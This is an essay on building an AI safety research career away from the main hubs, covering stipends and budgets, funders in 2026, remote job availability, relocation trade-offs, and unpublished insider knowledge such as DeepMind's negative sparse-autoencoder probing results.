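Stipends vary widely. In April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund granted $32,000 for a four-month extension of a MATS project in London ($8,000 a month) and $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research by someone who also planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires ($1,000 a month). The London grant may have included costs besides living expenses.

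The budget below extends both rates to a year with a two-month gap between grants. That is roughly the gap for someone who applies to Coefficient Giving on the day their money runs out, waits six weeks for a decision and gets paid two weeks later. Computing costs $1,500, the amount the fund gave Joshua Clymer to rent processors for one paper. The budget uses 30%, the middle of Habryka's range, for insurance, payroll taxes and administration. The 20% income tax is an assumption, since the real rate depends on the country and how it taxes grants.

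| | London | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months' stipend | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Computing | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Insurance, payroll taxes, administration | −$18,100 | −$2,000 |
| Income tax | −$12,100 | −$1,300 |
| Left for twelve months | $48,300 | $5,200 |
| Per month | about $4,000 | about $430 |

The allowance for insurance is probably too high for London, where the National Health Service covers most medical care. Even so, the grantee there ends up with about half of the $96,000 a year that the monthly rate adds up to.

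Rent and food are cheaper in Buenos Aires than in London, but computing is not, so spending $1,500 on it uses 2% of the London stipend and 15% of the Buenos Aires one. The Buenos Aires stipend would not cover a larger experiment. The fund gave another researcher $11,300 for computing alone, more than the Buenos Aires grantee would receive in ten months. Researchers in cheap cities should therefore request computing as a separate item, and funders who compare total budgets should expect it to be a large share of these researchers' budgets.

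### Where the money comes from in 2026

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh writes that the fund is closing partly because its managers have other work they think is more valuable and many more funders have entered the field since 2017. Some of the grants he most wanted to make, including some to individuals, were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, so he had begun to limit what he would consider. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

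EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* is that successor. It has a full-time team, takes applications at any time and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. Individuals can apply without an introduction, which Parikh particularly wanted to preserve. But it started with only about $1 million, enough for about 26 grants of the old fund's average size. EA Funds also argues that the field has many ways to train people but too few organisations to employ them, so an applicant who plans to found an organisation may do better than one who wants another year of solo research. The fund has promised a first report by the end of 2026. Giving What We Can says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not yet evaluated the new fund.

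BlueDot now makes far more small grants than the old fund did. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million, about $3,200 each, and 84 career grants worth $5.3 million, about $63,000 each. The career grants are for people who will work full-time on moving into the field. Coefficient Giving's programme has a similar purpose and also pays for degrees. For a time from May 2026, the two organisations jointly reviewed applications to that programme, and Coefficient Giving made the final decisions. Joint review may save effort, but it leaves an applicant whom one set of reviewers has misjudged with fewer chances to be assessed independently by others.

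Experienced independent researchers seeking funding for research rather than training have fewer obvious options. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is open to individuals but is not mainly for direct research. Lightcone Commons can fund direct research, and expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round. Its staff initially rate every application, but the evaluators who advise donors don't have to read them all and can recommend people who never applied. An applicant the evaluators don't know may therefore need a good staff rating to get their attention.

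Manifund is a platform that gives individual "regrantors" a budget to spend as they see fit. It lists regrants from 2026 including $5,000 for a seminar on AI alignment, $13,000 for a history of ideas about the future and $100,000 for an organisation. A regrantor can decide quickly because nobody else has to agree, though that probably favours people the regrantor has already met. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a general programme for small projects funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6%.

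Governments have begun to fund this research abroad too. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The programme chose 60 projects and has £27 million from governments, companies and charities. The three projects that UK AISI describes in detail come from a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio and from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. This funding is useful to professors in countries with no safety organisations, but probably less useful to researchers working alone at home.

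### What grantees have achieved

In 2023, readers asked the Long-Term Future Fund what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. The fund's managers had made only light internal checks, which suggested that the grants often helped. They were planning proper evaluations, mostly by outside groups, and hoped to share data within months. No such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed, seven years after its first upskilling grant. Without one, people outside the fund can't tell how many recipients found work in the field or how many would have done so without the money.

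Zhang and colleagues describe the results of some grants, which they picked because they found them interesting. Clymer used his $1,500 to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also do so on hard ones, and published his finding that they generally don't. A $40,000 grant to turn two research posts into academic papers had led to two preprints but no formal publication. Gabriel Mukobi, whom the fund supported during a master's degree at Stanford, published several papers and got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to.

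Smith's case is the most impressive and the most disputed. He asked for money to build language-model tools for researchers but instead helped produce the sparse autoencoder results. The fund had also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the paper's first author. Linchuan Zhang called the sparse autoencoder work by independent researchers and by Anthropic some of the most meaningful progress of 2023. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft objected strongly that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because it alone gave others enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but said he lacked the expertise to judge.

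Coefficient Giving has published four success stories. Alexandra Souly, for example, left a job at Microsoft for a master's degree in London and now works at the AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai used his grant to change direction when a biosecurity organisation offered him an internship, which became a job. A funder naturally chooses its best cases for a page like this, and even Cai estimates that he would have entered the field without the money, though several months later.

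The old fund's records might still allow a fairer test. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, so some people got grants that year with ratings that would have meant rejection in 2023. Comparing them with people turned down in 2023 on similar ratings would be a version of the test that Thomas-Walters recommends for training programmes. The comparison would be rough, because the job market changed between the two years and the ratings may have drifted. Fifty-two grantees, who together received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, but an evaluator could report totals without naming anyone.

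### The dispute over unsupervised juniors

Defenders of these grants say they are a cheap way for people to find out whether research suits them. A software engineer in a city with no safety organisations can use a grant to take three months off, try to reproduce some papers and return to engineering if it goes badly. People could use their savings instead, but that would exclude anyone without savings. BlueDot accepts that a plan may fail and looks for one that will teach the applicant something either way. EA Funds adds that applicants who can't get money in time may settle for a safer job that does less good.

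A researcher at FAR.AI made the opposing case shortly after FTX collapsed. Training programmes were producing many junior researchers, the big organisations could hire only a few of them a year, and independent research on a grant had become the default for the rest. He doubted that many of them would become senior researchers without working alongside one, and could think of no other field that left juniors to work alone. He also thought juniors were taking a large personal risk, because two years of independent research without results look bad on a CV, whereas even a mediocre doctorate ends with a title.

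Others replied that a young field without settled methods suits people working alone, and that Einstein did his best early work outside a university, though he is a poor guide to what usually happens. One person made the more useful point that the alternatives are also hard to get, since many doctoral programmes accept fewer than 10% of applicants, and that these programmes make students teach. The same person expected the best junior researchers to be ready to lead teams after a year or two of their own research. That may be true, but most grantees need a plan that works for someone less exceptional.

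Independent researchers who joined the discussion mostly recognised the problem. One in London had spent nine months building skills and several more months on research, and had narrowly missed getting jobs at DeepMind and another local company. He found it hard to tell whether to persist with an idea when nobody more experienced was there to comment. Living in a hub had not solved this, though it improved his chances of finding people to share a desk with.

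Funders disagree about how to support junior researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers thought Mukobi's master's degree was less risky than independent research because a university offers more company and support. Coefficient Giving also funds degrees, but BlueDot generally won't because it thinks they are seldom the most direct route into the field. BlueDot should notice on its regular calls if a grantee is losing direction, but someone who is good at questioning a career plan may not be able to spot a flaw in an experiment.

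Many grantees do have a supervisor. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for several extensions of MATS projects, and for a junior researcher to spend nine months working with Owain Evans, who runs a safety research group. The objection therefore applies mainly to grants that come with no mentor, and above all to renewing them. Working without a mentor for three months is a reasonable experiment, but by the third renewal the grantee may have spent well over a year repeating mistakes that a colleague would have noticed in a week. Funders could pay for an hour of expert supervision a week, which at $200 an hour would add about $10,000 to a year's grant. However, the people best able to provide it are the senior researchers whom employers already struggle to find.

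## Remote jobs and the decision to relocate

A grant can pay for a year of research from almost anywhere, but most people eventually need an employer. Most employers in AI safety want their researchers in a particular city. In the 2023 tally of the 80,000 Hours job board, 61 of 112 AI safety and policy roles were in San Francisco, 16 in London, and 35 elsewhere or remote. The last group includes both remote jobs and office jobs in other cities, and the office jobs don't help someone who can't move.

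### How many research jobs are remote

AISafety.com's list of vacancies, *Jobs*, has 17 full-time AI posts in the research category dated between 20 February and 6 March 2026. Three were remote, six were in the Bay Area and two were in London. The other six were at three German universities (one was a PhD place) and at organisations in Montreal, Boston and Tel Aviv.

Only two of the 17 were open to people in any country. One was at Epoch AI, which studies and forecasts AI development, and the other was at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The third remote post, in alignment research at the company AE Studio, was only for people in the United States. Someone who couldn't leave Nairobi would therefore have found no job that involved running safety experiments.

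Two weeks of adverts is a small sample, but remote jobs are also scarce in a much larger count of the wider industry. Fast AI Jobs' *Only 13% of AI Startup Jobs Are Remote* (2026) covers 28,414 openings at AI start-ups. Counting hybrid jobs as on-site, 13% of these openings were remote, and the share was 6.2% among companies working on language models and generative AI. A count limited to AI safety jobs also depends on which jobs qualify. In *Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs*, the creator of one job board asked how to treat borderline roles, such as those in compliance.

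Job boards miss some openings. 80,000 Hours warns that its board may underrepresent roles outside the US and UK, partly because its staff find it harder to check adverts that aren't in English. Employers also fill many posts without advertising them, according to *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. People who live near employers are probably more likely to hear about these openings.

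### What "remote" means in an advert

Some remote jobs can be done from nearly any country. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, advertised for two remote AI policy researchers. It could legally hire in most countries and welcomed applicants from all time zones, but preferred that one of the two be based in Washington.

Other remote jobs are open only to people living in one country, or even near particular cities. In June 2026 *Effective altruism jobs* listed a biosafety post at OpenAI, testing models for dangerous behaviour, as "Remote (San Francisco, CA / Seattle, WA)". Someone in Ohio would need to ask whether they could apply, and someone in Kenya almost certainly couldn't.

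Some remote jobs involve regular travel. Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, advertised a remote events job for 2026 with four to eight trips a year. It strongly preferred people in the UK, on the US East Coast or in the Bay Area. The travel could be a pleasant way to keep in touch with colleagues, but it would be difficult for a single parent or someone who needs a visa for every trip.

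The location in an advert's heading can also mislead. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) gives the location as "Berkeley / London / Remote", but further down it says that the analyst can expect to work mostly in the Berkeley office. MATS would consider other arrangements for exceptional candidates. An applicant who would rather not relocate may want to ask about this before starting the application.

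### Where the main employers hire

80,000 Hours also labels employers by the regions where they hire. Of the 45 AI safety organisations it lists, 16 have the label "Remote, Global". Only five or six of these mainly do technical safety research, including FAR.AI, METR, the Alignment Research Center, Palisade Research and Apart Research. Most of the others work on policy, strategy or grants.

The table combines these labels with recent adverts.

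| Employer | Type | Where it hires for AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | Bay Area; some posts also in New York |
| OpenAI | AI company | San Francisco; some posts in London |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | London, Bay Area, New York |
| AE Studio | AI company | Los Angeles, or remote within the US |
| AI Security Institute | Government | London and the US West Coast |
| EU AI Office | Government | Continental Europe |
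| METR | Evaluator | Bay Area; some remote posts |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator | London and the US |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Bay Area |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Berkeley, or remote in most countries |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Remote in any country |

Counting employers overstates how common remote work is, because the largest ones offer little of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 95 open safety, policy and security roles between them on the 80,000 Hours list, and none of the three has the "Remote, Global" label. Even employers with the label may want some researchers on site. METR has the label, but in March 2026 *Jobs* gave only the Bay Area as the location for METR's senior research engineer post.

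AI companies hire for safety work in more than one city. OpenAI, for example, has advertised a *Data Scientist, Safety* post in London. But one of its alignment research posts required three days a week in the San Francisco office and came with help to relocate.

### Employers' reasons for wanting people on site

A junior researcher working from home may be stuck on a problem for days before anyone notices. FAR.AI hires research engineers remotely in most countries and supports them through code review, pair programming and regular individual meetings, all of which can be done over video calls. But FAR.AI requires significant experience in software engineering or machine learning, so its success is weak evidence that remote supervision would work for complete beginners.

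Some remote research jobs are open to people early in their careers. Epoch AI and AE Studio would both consider people with one to four years' experience for their remote jobs on a list from early 2026. Employers asked for at least five years' experience for five of the six Bay Area jobs on the same list.

The other common reason is speed. A developer at LessWrong, who had once looked for remote alignment work and found nothing suitable, guessed that going remote would reduce the site's three-person team's performance on routine software development by 30–40%. The developer expected a bigger loss on the team's other work, which included deciding what was worth doing, and thought most alignment organisations were in a similar position because they were small and had few people to coordinate the work.

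If the guess is right, a remote researcher would be worth hiring over the best local candidate only if they would be 1.4 to 1.7 times as productive when both worked in the same office. The figure would be higher if the remote researcher also slowed down colleagues. A gap that large is unlikely when many good people apply locally, but quite possible when the job needs a rare skill. Epoch AI's remote team may lose less productivity because collecting data and making forecasts are easier to divide into separate tasks.

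Some of the delay may come from time zones rather than distance. Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote in an older forum discussion that the company thought being on site was worth it for the culture, but that most of the friction in remote work came from time zone differences. He suggested that employers might do better to require a similar time zone. Such a rule would let a Bay Area organisation hire in Vancouver or Tijuana but would still exclude most of Asia and Africa.

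Security is a better reason to require office work at companies that build frontier models, because letting staff work on unreleased models from home creates more opportunities for theft. Yet OpenAI advertised its biosafety testing job as remote. FAR.AI also hires remotely and tests some companies' models before release, though it doesn't say whether its remote staff take part in those tests. The risk of theft doesn't apply to research on models that anyone can download. Governments are stricter because some of their posts require citizenship or a security clearance. Policy researchers often have to be in Washington or Brussels to meet the officials they advise.

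Employment law makes hiring abroad more complicated but seldom impossible. The Fund for Alignment Research (now FAR.AI) couldn't sponsor visas when it began hiring, but it could pay contractors outside the US. It now sponsors visas for people who come to Berkeley and employs people abroad through an employer of record, a company that acts as the legal employer in the worker's country. A small organisation may not want to pay for this service or learn how it works, but it no longer has to set up a foreign office to employ one researcher.

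### The argument about unused talent

An older LessWrong post, *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, argues that the field is missing able people who would do the work but won't move for it. The writer, who disclosed wanting a remote alignment job, described people with children, a mortgage or elderly parents, and others with little money or no family who could support them if a move to one of the world's most expensive regions went wrong. The writer expected these problems to be more common among people from poorer backgrounds.

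The post describes a trap for such people. Employers and funders look for successful careers elsewhere, good universities and earlier work on alignment. Someone with a full-time job and a family has little time for unpaid research, and less reason to do it if it can't lead to a remote job. So they never produce the evidence that would show employers what those employers had missed. They might agree to move for a secure senior job, but they would need a junior one first.

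The writer considers whether organisations could open in more cities, but there were only about 300 alignment researchers in the world at the time, too few for more than a handful of places. Even a city with one organisation would be a risky place to settle, because anyone who lost their job there might have to move again. The field has grown since then, and the jobs in Montreal and Boston show that some employers hire elsewhere, but the risk remains. The writer therefore prefers remote jobs, introductory programmes that people can do alongside full-time work, and hiring based on work samples. SPAR and AI Safety Camp now offer such programmes, but the vacancy counts show that remote jobs have not become available to the same extent.

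Nobody knows how many people would take remote jobs and do them well. One guess is that the number is fairly large, because many people never move. SPAR had 6,000 applicants for fall 2026, which suggests plenty of interest in remote research, but some of them would gladly move to Berkeley if offered a job there.

The main objection is that the field has too few supervisors and organisations, not too few applicants. The hiring managers John Teichman interviewed for MATS were short of experienced people who could guide juniors. If an organisation can supervise two juniors and already has a hundred good applicants nearby, accepting a thousand more applications from abroad will improve its choice a little but won't let it take on a third junior. One reader of the post added that grants for independent research are a poor substitute for a place on a team.

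This is a convincing objection to remote jobs for beginners, but a much weaker one for experienced people, who are the most likely to have a mortgage and children at school. A security engineer or research manager who won't leave Toronto could relieve the shortage of supervisors, and good research managers don't need to be outstanding researchers. Organisations that want more senior staff should probably offer senior posts remotely first, even if they keep junior researchers in the office.

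### What to compare before moving

Before moving, a person should compare the job they could get at a hub with the best one they could get without moving, including jobs outside AI safety. This comparison is fairly easy for anyone who already has an offer. Someone without an offer would be moving only for a better chance of getting one. Several large employers sponsor visas, so people can often apply from home and move only after getting the job.

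Moving for a higher salary may not leave someone better off. Escape the City (2026) carried an advert for a job at 80,000 Hours that paid $126,000–163,000 in San Francisco, $97,000–125,000 for remote staff elsewhere in the US, and $88,000–114,000 for remote staff in most other countries. At the bottom of these ranges, moving to San Francisco from abroad would raise the salary by $38,000. If we assume that tax takes 35% of the increase and rent rises by $2,000 a month, only $700 of the increase would be left after a year, before moving costs. A family's rent would probably rise by more. Money is much less of an obstacle for alignment researchers joining OpenAI, which advertised one such role with a base salary of $250,000–445,000.

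For someone deciding whether to relocate, the right to stay in the country matters as much as the salary. An employer's promise to sponsor a visa doesn't guarantee that the government will grant one, and some American work visas depend on a lottery. The decision also depends on whether a partner could work there and how long the person could stay if the job ended. On a six-month contract, someone whose visa is tied to the job has much less security than a colleague who is a citizen.

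The decision to relocate should also take into account how hard it would be to move back. Returning after a bad few months is much easier for someone who sublet their flat and took unpaid leave than for someone who sold a house and took two children out of school. Care for parents and time with friends have no market price, but a person can at least decide how many visits home they would need each year and budget for the fares.

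The best way to reduce this uncertainty is a trial stay. A fellowship at a hub that pays for housing, like the in-person version of MATS, gives someone about three months there at little cost. FAR.AI offers applicants a paid work trial of up to a week, which can show whether they like the work but not whether they would like living in Berkeley. Fellowships can also make life in a hub seem better than it would be after a move, because the organisers provide meals and company. Visitors should try to spend the last few weeks in an ordinary rented room at their own expense, and bring their partner if they have one.

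Before leaving home, the visitor should write down what would justify moving, such as a job offer or a mentor willing to work with them regularly, because after an enjoyable summer in Berkeley it is easy to treat the enjoyment as reason enough. They should also ask the people they most want to work with whether they would continue over video calls. If so, a few visits a year may be enough.

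## What people at the hubs know that remote researchers do not

A few visits a year can keep a collaboration going, but visitors miss whatever comes up while they are away. In 2024 a forum writer known as tlevin spent some time at Constellation in Berkeley, partly to learn how technical safety research had changed since September 2023. Asking on the office's Slack turned out to be quicker, and tlevin published the replies as *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*. Much of what people reported was already public, but someone who read only papers would probably have missed three of the things they mentioned. One person described unpublished work at Redwood Research on models that misbehave by design. Another had heard rumours of failed experiments that nobody had written up. A third thought that perhaps twice as many people there as a year earlier now saw information security as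 a top priority.

### Information that arrives late or never

At a hub, unpublished results spread through conversation, seminars and drafts. Everyone else usually waits months for the paper, which may never appear if the researchers lose interest.

Failed projects are even less likely to appear. The rumours on Slack were about scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check themselves. Several large papers on it had come out since September 2023, and the person who had heard the rumours found it harder to know what to conclude from those papers. A remote reader would have seen only the papers and might have thought the work was going better than it was.

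Opinions about which questions are worth asking also spread first by conversation. In the same Slack discussion, Neel Nanda said that many of the top interpretability teams were working on sparse autoencoders. He thought the method was very promising but said it had not yet clearly beaten simpler ones in a fair test on a real task. In March 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving this research lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in it.

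Insiders' opinions can therefore mislead people. Someone who heard only the enthusiasm in 2024 would have taken up sparse autoencoders shortly before a leading team moved on to other work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the wider surge of interest in this kind of interpretability misguided. According to Transformer, he attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of funders close to them. People far from the hubs are less exposed to such fashions, which may sometimes be an advantage.

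News about funding and unadvertised jobs often travels by word of mouth, and events are easy to miss too. Richard Möhn, who lived in southern Japan, wrote in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) that he had missed the best opportunities to meet researchers. He started a public calendar of upcoming events so that it wouldn't happen again.

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and seldom write down, is the hardest kind to get from a distance. The DeepMind team gave a rare written example in its 2025 post. It was training classifiers to recognise harmful requests, and had taken the harmful and harmless examples from different collections, which also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A classifier could therefore score well without learning anything about harm. A beginner working alone at home might trust that score, but an experienced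 colleague might suspect the problem after one look at the data.

### Offices, private documents and chat groups

Constellation says more than 200 people from dozens of AI safety organisations use its workspace each week, and hundreds of other researchers make shorter visits every year. It also hosts weekly guest talks in Berkeley. But tlevin got answers from a chat channel, which anyone with access could have used just as well from Lisbon.

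Private documents are similar. In a 2019 LessWrong post, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, Wei Dai wrote that drafts about AI safety often attracted about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who hardly ever wrote on public forums. Dai thought this was wasteful because nobody else would see any argument that the author rejected or had no room for.

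People who preferred private drafts replied that they could choose the best critics and make mistakes without leaving a permanent record. Anyone representing an organisation had to be more careful in public. One person said polishing a comment took three to five times as long, which often put them off writing it. Commenting on a particular line also made discussion easier.

These are good reasons for authors to keep drafts private, but doing so makes it hard for newcomers to join in. Dai got access to a couple of important drafts only because he found out about them by accident and asked for an invitation. He also worried that he wouldn't be invited again if he made one poor comment. A defender of private drafts thought newcomers could earn a place through good public comments, as long as people in the existing networks looked out for them. Another participant replied that people generally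 don't. Drafts can be sent anywhere, but living at a hub probably helps because people there get to know one another well enough to share them.

Nobody seems to have measured how much discussion has moved from forums to private documents since then. Some private discussions do become public. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released very lightly edited transcripts of Discord conversations between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah were among those who joined the later conversations. Remote readers could follow the disagreement in detail, but it was too late to take part.

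People who have worked or trained together also keep exchanging news after they change employers. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, as Transformer points out, and almost every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends at such a company or in their own office. A fellowship can give remote researchers some of these connections. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written by fellows Nanda supervised at MATS, reached conclusions similar to those of his DeepMind team at about the same time. The fellows were in regular contact with Nanda, who knew what both groups were finding.

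### Repeating work that insiders have already tried

Nobody seems to have documented a clear case of a remote researcher spending months on a question that insiders knew had already been tried without success. Such cases may not be rare, since the researcher might never find out. The AI Safety Camp team that studied deception for six weeks comes close, because Apollo Research was producing a similar paper at the time, but Apollo's work hadn't failed.

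DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders shows how it could happen. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether the features that an autoencoder finds would help to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training). They compared this with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier. If x is again a list of numbers from the model's internal state, the probe computes

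s = w · x + b

and labels the request harmful if s is above zero. Training sets w and b. The alternative was a probe that used only k of the autoencoder's features instead of all the numbers in x. The team hoped that a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar requests, because the probe would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including some jailbreaks the probes had not seen. The linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. A probe using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

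Suppose a researcher in Lima starts the same project in October 2024 on a six-month grant of $3,000 a month. She has read many papers about autoencoders, but few that report failures. Even in February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found surprisingly few reports of negative results on practical tasks. She reads DeepMind's post in late March, when her grant is about to end. The DeepMind team didn't say when it first had its results, but if it had them by New Year, a friend on the team could have saved her three months, or $9,000. Even a 10% chance of learning something like this would make a half-hour call worth $900 on average.

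Her work would still have some value. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results weren't enough to make them change direction, and that similar failures elsewhere helped persuade them. Another independent test would have added to that evidence if she had published it. A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the case against the method. It tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

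People at the hubs also repeat existing work. Natural language processing researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they pay too little attention to academic conferences. Those methods were already public, so a good literature search would have helped more than working in Berkeley.

### Living near a company and working for one

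Someone who moves to San Francisco can meet OpenAI's staff but still can't see its unreleased models. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris estimated that, for the purpose of making AI go well, working at a leading company would be about as informative as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know 2.5 months from now. The company employees he asked gave similar answers on the whole.

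Shlegeris, a researcher who talks to company staff all the time and hears plenty of rumours, is still about 2.5 months behind the staff in what he knows. A remote researcher is even further behind, because it takes time to hear what Shlegeris hears. Moving to a hub can shorten only this extra delay, and nobody seems to have estimated how long it is.

He thinks the most important thing employees know is how companies train their current models to behave well, what goes wrong and how they fix it. For example, companies have published little about how they do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. A commenter thought companies were already fairly open about this because OpenAI and Anthropic both write about the character they want their models to have, but those descriptions don't tell an outsider how to produce it.

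Employees also learn about new models early. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris thinks competition has since made such delays much shorter. He expects them to grow again if one company gets far ahead by using AI to speed up its own research. A two-month delay would then matter more, because more would happen in that time.

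His estimate may be too low. One commenter wrote that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and that hearing about such ideas is much more informative than reading Twitter posts. But employees have to wait for news of competitors too, and companies keep some projects secret from most of their staff. Some employees told Transformer that they had little more access to models than academics do.

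### What outsiders could study in 2026

Outside researchers in 2026 can do a lot with open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The DeepMind team tested one of these, Google's Gemma 2, so the researcher in Lima could have done the same experiment. Her only disadvantage was not knowing that someone else was already doing it.

Shlegeris thinks researchers can learn most of what matters about training methods from open-weight models, since these aren't far behind the best closed ones. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the gap is much larger outside coding and computer use, and that developers of open models may be less careful to keep test questions out of their training data. The gap matters less to someone studying how language models work in general than to someone trying to judge how dangerous the newest ones are.

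Research access programmes give outsiders some help in studying closed models. For instance, OpenAI gives its safety fellows API credits, which let them send requests to a model and study its answers from anywhere. But fellows can't see how the company trained the model, even if they work at Constellation.

Companies also publish some information about models that outsiders can't use. A month after deploying its Mythos model internally, Anthropic published evaluation results for it, though it had no plans at the time to release the model. Outsiders learned something about Mythos's abilities but couldn't check the results. California's SB 53 requires companies to report to the state's emergency services office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Those reports could be very useful to officials while giving researchers in other countries no information.

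### Why insiders don't share more

Researchers at the hubs often don't get round to writing up what they know, even when they have no particular reason to keep it secret. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others were too busy or didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. Over lunch at a hub, a researcher can tell the five people most likely to care about an idea, while writing a paper would take weeks.

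Commercial secrecy is harder to get around. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and several rounds of approval. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company held back work that made Google's models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Yet the interpretability team had published its disappointing results only days earlier, so the company was evidently willing to publish some failures, perhaps because these didn't make a product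 look bad.

Some researchers also keep their work private because they think publishing it would be dangerous. A method for making models safer may also make them more capable, and a company could use it to build powerful systems sooner. By January 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had kept its research private by default for more than four years, as Roman Leventov noted in *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* (2023).

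*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), by an independent researcher who writes as porby, includes an invented example of an outsider who can find no earlier work on a sensitive topic. The outsider can't tell whether nobody has tried it or nobody has published, has no trusted contacts to ask privately, and might reveal something dangerous by asking on a forum. Someone who had just started this kind of research replied that they had exactly this problem.

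### Ways to narrow the gap

porby proposed a private clearing house where researchers from any organisation could submit sensitive work, and a few trusted people would tell them about related projects. About a dozen people in the field responded to the idea. Some thought it might be useful, but none was keen to do the coordinating. porby also came to expect that staff at large organisations wouldn't share anything there that they wouldn't publish anyway.

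Publishing failures is more practical, especially if people can do it informally. The Google DeepMind team's 2025 post collected short pieces that the team didn't think suitable for a paper. An earlier update from the same team, inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates, included replications and negative results. Independent researchers can do this too. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025), who was on sabbatical to learn about AI safety, listed the abandoned projects that still seemed instructive.

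But a report of a failure comes out only after the work is over. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, ideally with a journal that promises to publish whatever they find. If DeepMind's plans had been public, the researcher in Lima could have found the project before beginning her own. But companies would probably register little, and independent researchers might fear losing an idea to a larger team.

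Recorded talks and public research agendas are better for learning what experts think is worth doing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a recorded talk with a transcript, Nanda explained his team's new direction one day after publishing two posts about it. In its earlier post on autoencoders, the team named the subjects it would turn to next and described the kind of autoencoder project it would still like to see. Newsletters save time, but they mostly summarise what is already public.

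Remote researchers can also ask people in the field directly. porby wrote that many of them will answer a polite message that doesn't ask for too much, and advised letting them decide whether they have time rather than assuming they don't. For anything that isn't sensitive, a good message would describe the planned experiment in a few sentences and ask whether the person knows of anyone who has tried it. People at the hubs could help by repeating tlevin's question every few months and publishing the answers, which would take much less time than writing a paper.

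## Isolation, feedback and becoming known

A researcher may only need to message a stranger to find out whether someone has already tried an experiment. It is much harder to find people who will follow a project from week to week and then recommend the researcher to a funder. Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan, but did not find enough people to do this and stopped in March 2020.

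### Richard Möhn's four years in Kagoshima

Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science when he became a research student at Kagoshima University in April 2016. He experimented with interrupting systems that learn from rewards and spent much of his time trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. A single application could take him a week. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software that he hoped would persuade an organisation to hire him, but none did.

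Paul Christiano then paid him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn left his part-time job, built a program based on Christiano's ideas, listed 23 possible research projects and ran experiments for one of them. Christiano didn't continue the funding, and two grant funds rejected Möhn's applications. AI Safety Camp accepted him for its 2020 edition in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't raise the money to support himself during the camp.

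Möhn drew a diagram of what an independent researcher needs and how each thing depends on the others. Money buys time for study and research, and time and knowledge produce results. Results bring in more money, and so do relationships with people whom fund managers trust. Relationships also improve the results, through feedback, encouragement, quick answers to technical questions and sometimes access to computers. Someone who lives near other researchers forms these relationships naturally. Möhn didn't want to move, for family reasons, so he would have had to travel, which takes time and money. He thought more funding would have solved all the circular problems in the diagram, but he had too few results and relationships to get it.

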